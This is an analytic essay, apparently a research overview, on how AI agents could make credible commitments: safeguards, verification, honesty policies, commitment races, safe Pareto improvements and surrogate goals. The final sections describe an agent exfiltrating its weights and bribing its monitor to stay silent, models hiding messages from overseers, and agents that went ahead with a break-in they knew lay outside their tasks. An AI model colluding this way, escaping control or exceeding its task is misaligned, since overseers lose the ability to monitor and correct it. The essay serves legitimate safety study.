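Safeguards that stop only two attacks in five lower the value of a first strike from 12 to 7.2. Each agent then holds back unless it thinks the other is more likely than not to attempt an attack. If the safeguards stop three in five, each agent holds back whatever it expects the other to do. These results hold only if an agent compares payoffs. Against an agent that doesn't mind being shut down, B has to rely on the safeguards to stop the attack.

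Hidden copies weaken the result considerably. Suppose B is certain that A's principal is hostile and thinks there is a 20% chance that the principal also runs a copy of A without safeguards. Even if the safeguards on the known copy never fail, B should then expect an attack to get through at least 20% of the time, which is above 1/6. So control safeguards reassure B only as far as B can rule out hidden systems, which attestation can't do.

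### Agents that keep their principals' agreements

Companies and states act only through their people and agents, so an agreement between two companies is worth little if neither can show that its agents will comply.

Suppose two AI companies are considering an agreement to share their profits, so that neither has to neglect safety to win a race. One of them has built an agent to maximise its share price. The agent could set up a subagent that earns money secretly and sends it straight to the shareholders. Because the money would never pass through the company, the other company would struggle to claim its part of the profits, and the agent might corrupt the court that heard the case. The second company therefore has good reason not to sign, even if it trusts the people who run the first.

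A non-aggression pact has the same weakness. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, discuss one possible answer: designing agents that obey the law. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) applies the idea to agreements between states. Under this proposal, agents would carry out their principals' instructions except where this would breach a chosen treaty. Before acting, an agent would use some computing time to consider whether its plan was legal.

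*Mind The Gap* (2026) identifies a technical gap in this proposal, which assumes that an agent can reflect on legal issues and decide to refuse. The assumption matters because most of the agents that joined the break-in at Hugging Face recognised that it was outside their tasks and went ahead anyway.

Two companies could write this kind of design into a pact. Each would promise that all its sufficiently capable agents will treat the pact as binding. Each would also let a neutral inspector, bound by confidentiality, check how it develops those agents. If a term was unclear, both would follow the interpretation that restricts their agents more. They might also agree not to use AI in a legal dispute over the pact unless the other side had access to the same system, because a company with a much better AI lawyer could otherwise argue its way out of the pact.

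Treaty-following agents and control safeguards protect B against different dangers. A treaty-following agent would refuse its principal's order to attack, but B would have to trust the training that made it refuse. Control safeguards don't depend on A's character, but A's principal operates them and may itself want to attack.

### Who can lift the safeguards

A developer can normally switch off safeguards it installed to protect itself. In July, OpenAI tested its models with their refusals deliberately reduced, for what it considered a good reason. B can rely on A's safeguards only if A's principal cannot switch them off alone.

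Shutting people out entirely would be a dangerous way to make a promise believable, because nobody could then stop an agent that goes wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human can't intervene, which gives principals more reason to delegate to AI agents.

The pact could let A's principal halt A or tighten its limits at any time, but require outside consent to loosen them. Someone would have to decide which changes count as loosening, which is difficult because a software update might repair one weakness and create another. B could also refuse to approve a repair that A needed, to keep A at a disadvantage.

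Several independent guardians could make this decision instead of B. Suppose that three must all agree before A's principal can loosen anything, and that each has a 10% chance of giving in to a bribe. The chance that all three give in is 0.1%. But if each also has a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a necessary repair, the chance that the repair is blocked is 27%. Requiring only two of the three to agree would reduce that chance to 2.8%, but raise the chance of a corrupt approval from 0.1% to 2.8%.

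### Inspection without exposure

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) defines verification mechanisms as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following agreed rules, typically by detecting violations. It treats sophisticated, well-resourced states as the main threat to such agreements. Letting such a state inspect safeguards is risky, because its inspectors would also be the people best able to exploit what they learned. B might use that knowledge to turn A against its own principal, and it might eventually leak to A itself.

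The conditional disclosure programs that Di Giovanni and Clifton designed would help if the danger came from B's program, but not if a person on B's side remembered the details and used them later. A neutral inspector could reveal less to B. For example, B's experts might propose tests, and the inspector would run them and tell B only whether each one passed or failed.

The number of tests needed depends on how much B could lose. Suppose testers play a hostile agent and the safeguards stop all 17 attempts. If more than a sixth of attempts could get through, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so it is fairly good evidence that the safeguards meet the requirement in the strike game. If B would lose 10,000 instead of 10 when struck, the highest tolerable probability of a successful attack falls to about 1 in 5,000, and the safeguards would have to stop about 15,000 attempts in a row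 for B to be equally confident.

The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and as good as anything A would try. B would learn little about one idea from fifteen thousand variations on another. B also has to know that A still runs under the safeguards that passed the tests, and attestation would help with that.

### When agents outgrow their safeguards

Testers can imitate only the strategies they can think of. *Controlling the options AIs can pursue* identifies this as the core difficulty in restricting advanced AI systems. Such systems might seek power in ways that people couldn't have devised, or couldn't recognise as a problem at the time. People therefore can't ensure in advance that a system has no harmful options, and can't always detect when it is using one.

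Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional company in March 2028 whose AI agents do nearly all its software engineering. Its safety team doesn't know whether the current model is scheming, which means secretly working against its developers. Tests of the safeguards are becoming less reliable, and a much more capable model is about to arrive. The company no longer knows how well its own safeguards work, so it could hardly convince a rival that they work.

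A new model can therefore suddenly change the strike game. If safeguards let through 5% of A's attacks today but would let through 30% of attacks by a stronger successor, B can accept even a hostile A now, but not after the upgrade. If B expects the upgrade, it has a motive to strike preventively while the safeguards still work.

A pact could require A's principal to keep a new model out of use until the safeguards have passed new tests with it. That would give B time to respond, but each delay would cost A's principal money, and B could prolong the tests to hold a competitor back. The principal might also use the model secretly before the tests. The promise could instead expire whenever either side changed models. It would then last only as long as the evidence for it, but the two sides would have to renegotiate just when one of them was growing stronger.

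Perfect safeguards may not be necessary. *Freeing Thucydides* argues that an agreement only has to be better than the alternatives, such as a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind, and that the parties may accept some uncertainty. The strike game supports this when losses are moderate. When one failure could permanently destroy a party, even a small risk may be too much, particularly if it recurs every month.

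### Going first and acting alone

One side has to accept the safeguards first. If a first strike is worth 12, that side takes a risk, because its rival would rather attack than install safeguards of its own.

The danger is greater if the safeguards also slow A's defence. An agent that needs approval before it blocks traffic or moves its data may respond too late. The two principals could exempt purely defensive actions, but they would have to agree in advance on which actions qualify. A neutral operator could also switch on both sets of safeguards at once. Without such an operator, A's principal could set A's safeguards to expire after a week unless B's had passed inspection by then, though A would still be exposed during that week.

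An agent without a principal may be able to remove any restraint it builds for itself. It could put itself in the custody of a third party, but then it would have to trust that party not to change or delete it. It might instead give the dangerous tools to a subagent that can follow only instructions that outsiders have audited. The rival would then have to check only the subagent.

Economists call the general approach strategic delegation. For example, a manager whose job is to keep a company in a market responds to threats differently from one who cares only about profit. Leskelä warns that a delegate that differs from its principal only in its goals may be just as hard to understand as the principal. One remedy is to train the delegate for a single negotiation and let the other side watch the training. But enforcing the result in the wider world would probably take a more capable agent,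 whose conduct would again be hard to check.

*Freeing Thucydides* suggests that advanced AI systems could also train a successor together or hold its weights in joint custody, so that no single party could alter it. The paper acknowledges that one side might subtly sabotage the joint successor, and that every verification method must itself be verified.

### Why a controlled agent may doubt promises

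A pact usually requires A to believe B as well. The safeguards that make A's promise more believable can make it harder for A to believe B, because they often give A's principal control over what A sees. If the principal tells A that B has signed the pact and that B's safeguards have passed inspection, A may have no way to check. The message could be a test, or an attempt to keep A calm while the principal prepares an attack.

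Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* describes the same problem in promises between developers and their AI systems. Developers control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and they routinely test it in invented situations. An AI offered payment for revealing that its goals conflict with its developers' might reasonably suspect that the offer is a test and that it would get nothing in return for the information.

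There are reasons to make deals with an AI besides fairness to it. Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?* reports the argument that an AI without cooperative options has only uncooperative ones left, but adds that people have mostly discussed such deals informally, at conference dinners and in online comments. Finlinson's *Control, Cooperation and AI Welfare* also argues for balancing control with cooperation, partly because advanced systems may deserve moral consideration.

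In a pact, A's doubts about B could undermine B's trust in A. If A doesn't believe that B is peaceful, it may try a pre-emptive strike. The safeguards might stop the strike, but B could learn of the attempt and conclude that A was hostile all along.

Nardo (2025), in *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs*, suggests relying on people the AI trusts. Since an AI can't sign contracts, the company would sign them with several individuals, agreeing to pay them if the AI behaved safely and usefully. Each would promise the AI to spend the money as it asked. Courts could make the company pay, but would not enforce the individuals' promises to the AI. The AI would have to trust the individuals and contract enforcement, but not the company's word.

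The same arrangement might support a non-aggression pact. If B attacks, B's principal could owe damages to people A trusts, who could still collect the money after A had gone offline.

Readers of the proposal raised two strong objections, that people who bargain with a system known to be good at manipulation are likely to lose, and that the AI can't tell whether the company really signed the contracts or faked the evidence. Nardo conceded the second point but distinguished tight from loose deployment. In a tight deployment, the developer filters, monitors and edits what goes in and out of the system, and probably has too much influence over its beliefs to make a credible promise. In a loose deployment, the system moves around the internet or the physical world and sees too much for the developer to fake. For example, a convincing video call from a trusted person is harder to fake than an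 email.

But an agent deployed with looser safeguards is harder to monitor. If a principal loosened A's safeguards so that A could verify B's promise, B would have less reason to believe A's promise. The principal might avoid this by opening a single protected channel for A to question a neutral inspector and keeping A's other limits in place, though A would still have to believe that the channel was real.

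### Honesty policies

Redwood Research proposes that developers decide in advance when they will be honest with AI systems, and then stick to it. *Being honest with AIs* makes three suggestions that a company could combine:

- The company never deceives an AI in situations where honest deals would matter, such as offers of payment for revealing its goals. It also avoids staging fake versions of them.
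- It chooses a secret or public phrase and never lies to an AI in a context that contains it.
- It promises to compensate an AI that suffers by its own standards because it helped the company, especially if the company had deceived it.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* proposes rules for a hypothetical AI company. Only designated administrators could use the markers that signal honesty, and the company would filter those markers out of messages from anyone else. It would log every use, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report each quarter. The company would protect employees who reported violations. It would keep the weights of every deployed model so it could compensate the model later.

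The policy would be useful in a pact because a principal could use it to mark a report on B's safeguards as true. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is hostile, slightly above the limit of 1/6 in the strike game. If the principal would call B peaceful whatever it knew, the message changes nothing and A still prefers to strike. If the principal would always call B peaceful when it is, but only one time in ten when it is hostile, the message lowers A's estimate to about 2.4% and A holds back.

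Companies could also prevent impersonation. Forethought suggests that if other companies share their honesty markers, a company filter them out. B then couldn't pose as A's principal by adding a marker to its messages.

Developers may want to mislead an AI about its security measures to make them harder to defeat. *Being honest with AIs* points out that developers could get most of this benefit by telling the AI that some of what it has seen about the measures is false, without saying which parts. A's principal could likewise keep A uncertain about its own restrictions while telling it the truth about the pact and about B.

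Honesty policies that ban fake deals rule out some safety experiments, and developers learn a great deal by putting models in strange, invented situations. Forethought's draft therefore allows a company to test a model with false offers if it has no other way to make sure the model resists manipulation. The company would first have to try to train the model to understand that the usual assurances don't apply to it.

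An AI also has to believe that the policy exists, since a developer could invent both the policy and the online discussion of it. Forethought thinks that advanced models may be able to tell real online conversations from synthetic ones, or may judge such an elaborate fake unlikely. It recommends adopting a policy early, so that a public record builds up, and training models on internal records of the policy, including records of violations. Cryptography is not an easy alternative. *Being honest with AIs* identifies no method by which a language model could check a secret key without outside tools, and the developer could tamper with those tools.

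Even if A believed the policy, the policy would cover only statements by A's own developer. If B deceived the inspectors, A's principal could honestly pass on their mistaken report. The promise to compensate A also assumes that A would survive a strike its principal had told it not to expect, or that someone could restore it from saved weights.

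## How the power to commit can cause conflict

Most of the devices described so far can make an agent's threats believable as well as its promises. In the strike game where a first strike is worth 8 and peace is worth 10, A is no danger to B if B trusts it. Suppose A demands computing power worth 4 and threatens to disable B if B refuses. If B refuses, A gets 8 by carrying out the threat and 10 by dropping it. B can work this out, so it refuses, and A does nothing.

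Now suppose A gives a neutral holder a deposit of 3, which A forfeits if B refuses to pay and A doesn't attack. If B refused, A would then get only 7 by dropping the threat, so it would attack. B can pay and keep 6, or refuse and get −10, so it pays, and A ends up with 14. The holder and the attestation work as they would for a promise of peace, except that A loses its deposit by staying peaceful.

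Some agents might carry out costly threats without a commitment device, as the Effective Altruism Foundation's research agenda on conflict between AI systems points out. In experiments where one person proposes how to split some money and another can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing, people typically reject unfair splits. AI agents that learn humanlike habits might do the same.

### Extortion and brinkmanship

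*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use" and gives ransomware as an example. A criminal who has encrypted a company's files can carry out the threat by doing nothing, but the victim can't be sure the criminal will restore the files after payment. A device that guaranteed this would lead more victims to pay, so even a device that worked only for promises, not threats, would help some extortionists.

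Coercion with AI-controlled weapons could also become more frequent. A simple automatic system like Dead Hand responds to one kind of event. An AI system that could judge whether a rival had met a long list of demands would let its owner threaten force over much more complicated matters.

Believable threats can encourage brinkmanship, which means raising the risk of a disaster that neither side wants in order to make the other give way. A's threat is stronger if A's principal can't call off the attack, because B can't hope that the principal will lose its nerve. But then nobody can correct a mistake either. In 2003, during the Iraq war, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. The operators had one minute to override the system but trusted it instead. A principal that had given up the override to make a threat believable would have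 had no chance to intervene.

B can protect itself by committing never to pay. If A learns of this before making a threat, it has no reason to make one. If A learns of it too late, A attacks and gets 8, while B gets −10. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other does.

### Races to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described how agents that judge actions by their consequences can end up rushing to commit as early as possible, even though committing too soon can be disastrous. He called his claims "vaguely stated and weakly held", but later added that they had held up over time.

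The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, describes a simple case in its 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each bind a successor to demand 60% of a contested resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done. Suppose the resource is worth 100 and verification takes an hour. If the demands add up to more than 100, the successors fight. Each has an even chance of winning the whole resource and loses 30 either way, so fighting is worth 20 to each on average.

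| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | A binds its successor to demand 60 |
| 9:30 | B can't yet see this and binds its successor to demand 60 |
| 10:00 | B verifies A's commitment and learns that the demands add up to 120 |
| 10:30 | A verifies B's commitment, and neither can withdraw |

If B had seen A's commitment at 9:00, it would have settled for 40, which is twice what it can expect from the fight.

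The delay matters more when both AIs are in a hurry. If each commits at a random moment during a day, they have about an 8% chance of committing within an hour of each other. If each commits at a random moment in the first two hours, the chance is 75%. Cutting verification to one minute would reduce that 75% to under 2%. But faster verification would not stop the race, because the AI that committed first would still get 60 and leave the other with 40.

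Each AI's decision can be reasonable given what it knows. Suppose an AI that waits gets 40 if the other commits and 50 if neither does. Let *q* be its estimate of the probability that the other will commit without seeing its commitment. Committing has an expected payoff of 60 − 40*q* and waiting has one of 50 − 10*q*, so the AI commits if *q* is below 1/3. Two AIs that both estimate *q* at 25% will both commit, and their successors will fight.

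The Effective Altruism Foundation compares such situations to Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. The danger comes from overconfidence, because an agent commits in the expectation that the other will hold back. In the strike game, by contrast, an agent attacks because it expects to be attacked.

The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that each AI might prefer a rigid demand, even though a demand it could withdraw might seem safer. If an AI committed to demanding 60 unless it found that the other had made an incompatible commitment, a rival that knew this could demand 60 without any risk.

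Programs that read each other can also clash, because their owners choose them before the programs meet. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each principal has a favourite time slot, worth 3 to that principal and 1 to the other. A third slot is worth 1 to both, and failing to meet is worth 0. If each principal expects the other's program to demand its principal's favourite slot but give way to a program that always insists, each does best by submitting a program that always insists. Both do so, and the meeting never takes place.

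A more careful threat would take effect only if the rival rejected a particular split. This works if both sides calculate the same split. If they are dividing 100, and A's method gives A 55 while B's method gives B 50, they end up fighting over a difference of 5.

### Changing what happens when demands clash

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. If the two successors were certain to fight, replacing the fight with an even-odds lottery would be a Pareto improvement, since the lottery is worth 50 to each and the fight is worth 20. But each AI may expect the other to back down, and so expect to get 60, and then neither would accept the lottery. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) points out that this kind of disagreement can prevent a deal even between players that can make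 any joint promise binding.

A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves none of them worse off, no matter how they would have bargained without it. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced the idea in 2021. The agents can keep their original demands and change only what happens if those demands clash, without having to agree on a fair split or on who would have backed down.

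One way to do this is a renegotiation program. Each agent starts with a default program, such as "demand 60 and fight if the other side refuses," and wraps it in a second program that works as follows:

1. Check whether the rival's program also renegotiates. If it doesn't, follow the default.
2. If it does, work out what the two defaults would do to each other. Here they would fight.
3. Look up what to propose in place of that outcome, such as a lottery with the same odds as the fight.
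4. If the rival's program proposes the same replacement, carry it out. Otherwise, follow the default.

Both agents still demand 60, but a clash now leads to a lottery worth 50 instead of a fight worth 20. If B's default had been to accept 40, A would have got its 60 as before. The agents could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war, for which the Center on Long-Term Risk sees a historical precedent in single combat. In either case, the agents still need a reliable commitment device to stop the loser from changing its mind and fighting.

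The replacement can be as small a change as the agents like. In one of the Center's examples, A demands half of the influence over a successor's values, and B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Their renegotiation programs keep both demands but replace the doomsday device with an ordinary struggle for control.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld replace a whole game in this way. In their version of Chicken, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, and binding rules turn what they wrote into real actions and payments.

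| What the players choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only player 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves the players' relative preferences unchanged, so they have reason to expect each other to play as they would have played the original. If both write "dare," they crash only five times in twelve and otherwise both swerve. The other improvements come from an outcome worth 8 to player 1 and nothing to player 2, which player 2 would choose only if player 1 had to share the gain. Not every game has a replacement like this, but payments that share gains made replacements considerably more common in randomly generated games.

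### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal protects an agent from threats by giving the threatener something harmless to threaten. Suppose B's principal builds a successor that cares about a worthless file as much as its servers. A would lose 2 by disabling the servers and 1.9 by deleting the file. If the successor is equally likely to give in to either threat, A does better by threatening the file.

If the successor pays, A gets 14 and B's principal gets 6, as before. If it refuses, A deletes the file and gets 8.1 instead of 8, and the principal keeps 10 instead of getting −10. The principal avoids the damage without weakening A's bargaining position.

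Carrying out a threat against the file must be only slightly less harmful to A than carrying out one against the servers. A gains on average from threatening the servers if the successor gives in more than a third of the time. If A lost only 0.5 by deleting the file, it would gain on average from threatening the file if the successor gave in more than a ninth of the time, so the surrogate goal would lead A to make threats it would otherwise not have made.

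The Effective Altruism Foundation lists several problems with this approach. A has to believe that the successor cares about the file, but AI systems are unlikely to have goals that outsiders can easily identify. A cryptographic proof might reveal the goal without revealing how the successor would respond to a threat. The successor might also protect the file with a second surrogate goal, and that one with a third. Each would have to be a little easier to threaten than the one before, so the successor might end up giving away much more.

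### Why an agent might refuse

A safe Pareto improvement makes a clash less damaging, which can encourage agents to demand more. Without renegotiation, an AI in the race to commit would demand 60 only if it thought the chance *q* that the other would do the same was below 1/3. With the lottery in place, committing is worth 60 − 10*q* and waiting is worth 50 − 10*q*, so committing is better by 10 whatever the AI expects the other to do. The AI would then make higher demands of rivals that had agreed to the lottery and get into more real fights with those that hadn't.

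B therefore has reason to take part only if doing so doesn't raise A's demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two ways to define this condition. Under participation independence, A demands the same as it would have if B had refused to take part. Under foreknowledge independence, A demands the same as it would have if it had known in advance that B would refuse. If A demands 60 from everyone but would have demanded only 50 had it known that B would refuse, it meets the first condition but not the second. The Center has not settled whether the second, stricter condition is necessary.

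Either condition requires B to know what A would have done in a situation that never arose. B can learn this from the code of a short program, but not from a neural network. Surrogate goals might be easier to check, since B would only need to verify that A had left the bargaining to an agent with the new goal. But they arguably work only if A adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment.

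An agent might also fear that rivals which refuse to take part will bargain harder against agents willing to renegotiate. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, if nobody punishes this willingness, each player can do at least as well with some renegotiation program as without one. A related result guarantees each player at least its lowest payoff among all efficient outcomes, those where nobody can gain without somebody else losing. In the meeting example, both principals would get at least 1 instead of 0.

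The assumption seems plausible if agents examine each other's programs closely. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that they might instead react to something as crude as whether a rival renegotiates at all. It also reports that one of the published algorithms is flawed because it offers a fallback to any rival that renegotiates, however aggressively, so a rival would lose little by bargaining harder. The Center thinks the flaw is easy to repair but has not confirmed this.

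Finally, the agents could propose different replacements. If A wants a lottery with even odds and B thinks it would win the fight 70% of the time, they would have to bargain over the odds. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each agent offer several replacements, none of which gives the rival more than it would get by surrendering completely.

### Would capable agents work this out themselves?

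The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks capable agents are likely to discover and adopt safe Pareto improvements without help, since these benefit everyone. But it worries that people or less capable AI systems will first make commitments that rule them out. In the race to commit, for example, a successor that understood renegotiation perfectly would still have to demand 60 if its predecessor had unconditionally bound it to do so.

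Sensible safety rules could have the same effect. Suppose developers forbid an AI from changing its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't consult anyone. But a developer might reasonably hesitate, since a badly aligned AI could misuse any exception to such a rule.

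Another reply is that no rational agent would threaten a rival known never to give in. This holds only if the threatener knows the rival's policy before committing itself, and an agent in a race to commit may not.

There is little evidence about current AI systems. The Center on Long-Term Risk reports, from its own experience, that models are mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements even with plenty of background material, and it plans systematic tests. In a 2026 course announcement, it estimated that only about two and a half full-time researchers were working on the question.

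### Collusion against overseers

Agents that can make binding promises to one another could also use them to cooperate against the people who oversee them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* defines collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems and warns that many proposals for safe AI depend on systems not colluding. For example, a developer might use one model to monitor another, which could fail if the two colluded.

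Suppose a monitor notices that A is copying its own weights to an outside server. A offers to share what it gains if the monitor stays silent. Without a commitment device, A has no reason to keep its promise once it has escaped, so the monitor has little reason to accept. The distrust that makes peace difficult therefore also protects the overseers. A deposit or a pair of programs that read each other could remove that protection. If the monitor and A were copies of the same model, each could run the copies-only program with "stay silent" in place of "hold back."

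Even simple systems may collude without any binding pact. After German petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms, margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other. Language models can also hide messages in ordinary text. In a 2024 experiment on models that are now old, GPT-4 passed a secret message to another model undetected by an equally capable overseer in 26% of attempts, compared with 18% for GPT-3.5. The success rate rose when the communicating models shared knowledge that the overseer lacked.

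Overseers could use different models for the agent and its monitor, or have a program reword all messages to disrupt hidden signals. These precautions conflict with a non-aggression pact between A and B if the pact requires the agents to inspect each other directly. The principals could instead exchange the evidence themselves and recognise only pledges that both sets of overseers can read.

Even a pledge that covers only attacks could cause problems. If A promises never to disable B, it can't help B's principal shut B down if B escapes. The pact would need an exception for attacks that B's principal requests, and a reliable way to authenticate those requests.

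### Limiting a device to pledges of non-attack

A device that removes A's ability to attack can't also support a threat to attack. Foreclosure guarantees are therefore the safest kind in this respect, but an agent that disarms alone becomes an easier target for other agents' threats.

Conditional promises are harder to separate from threats. "I will hold back if and only if you do" includes a threat to attack, and without that threat the promise would not solve the Prisoner's Dilemma. A device could accept this condition but reject any that involves money, computing power or other concessions. It would then reject "I won't attack you if you pay me", even though that sounds like a promise. A neutral party would still have to decide what counts as an attack, since A could describe B's refusal to share its servers as one.

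A could also demand payment for signing the pledge. If a first strike is worth 8 to A, B can refuse, because A prefers peace even without the pledge. If it is worth 12, B may have to pay. Paying would leave both better off than if A attacked, but it would also give agents more reason to acquire the means of attack, so that they could demand payment for not using them.

A rule that a human must always be able to halt an attack would weaken threats much more than promises. A principal can stop its agent without breaking a promise of peace, but a threat is less credible if someone may call it off. The rule would also weaken legitimate threats of retaliation, so the agents would have to rely more on defences and deposits. A principal that wanted to threaten others would have reason to secretly disable the halt switch, so rivals would need to inspect the switch.

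The risk of conflict depends largely on who operates the commitment device. A court or a neutral holder can refuse to enforce a contract that penalises someone for not attacking. A smart contract on a public ledger executes whatever its authors wrote, unless the ledger's rules exclude such penalties.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* says it is probably impossible to fully separate the beneficial uses of commitment from the harmful ones, and suggests developing institutions that favour cooperation. One example is a reputation system, which would require agents to have identities that they can't easily discard. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to bear its own losses each time it carried one out, and escape punishment afterwards.
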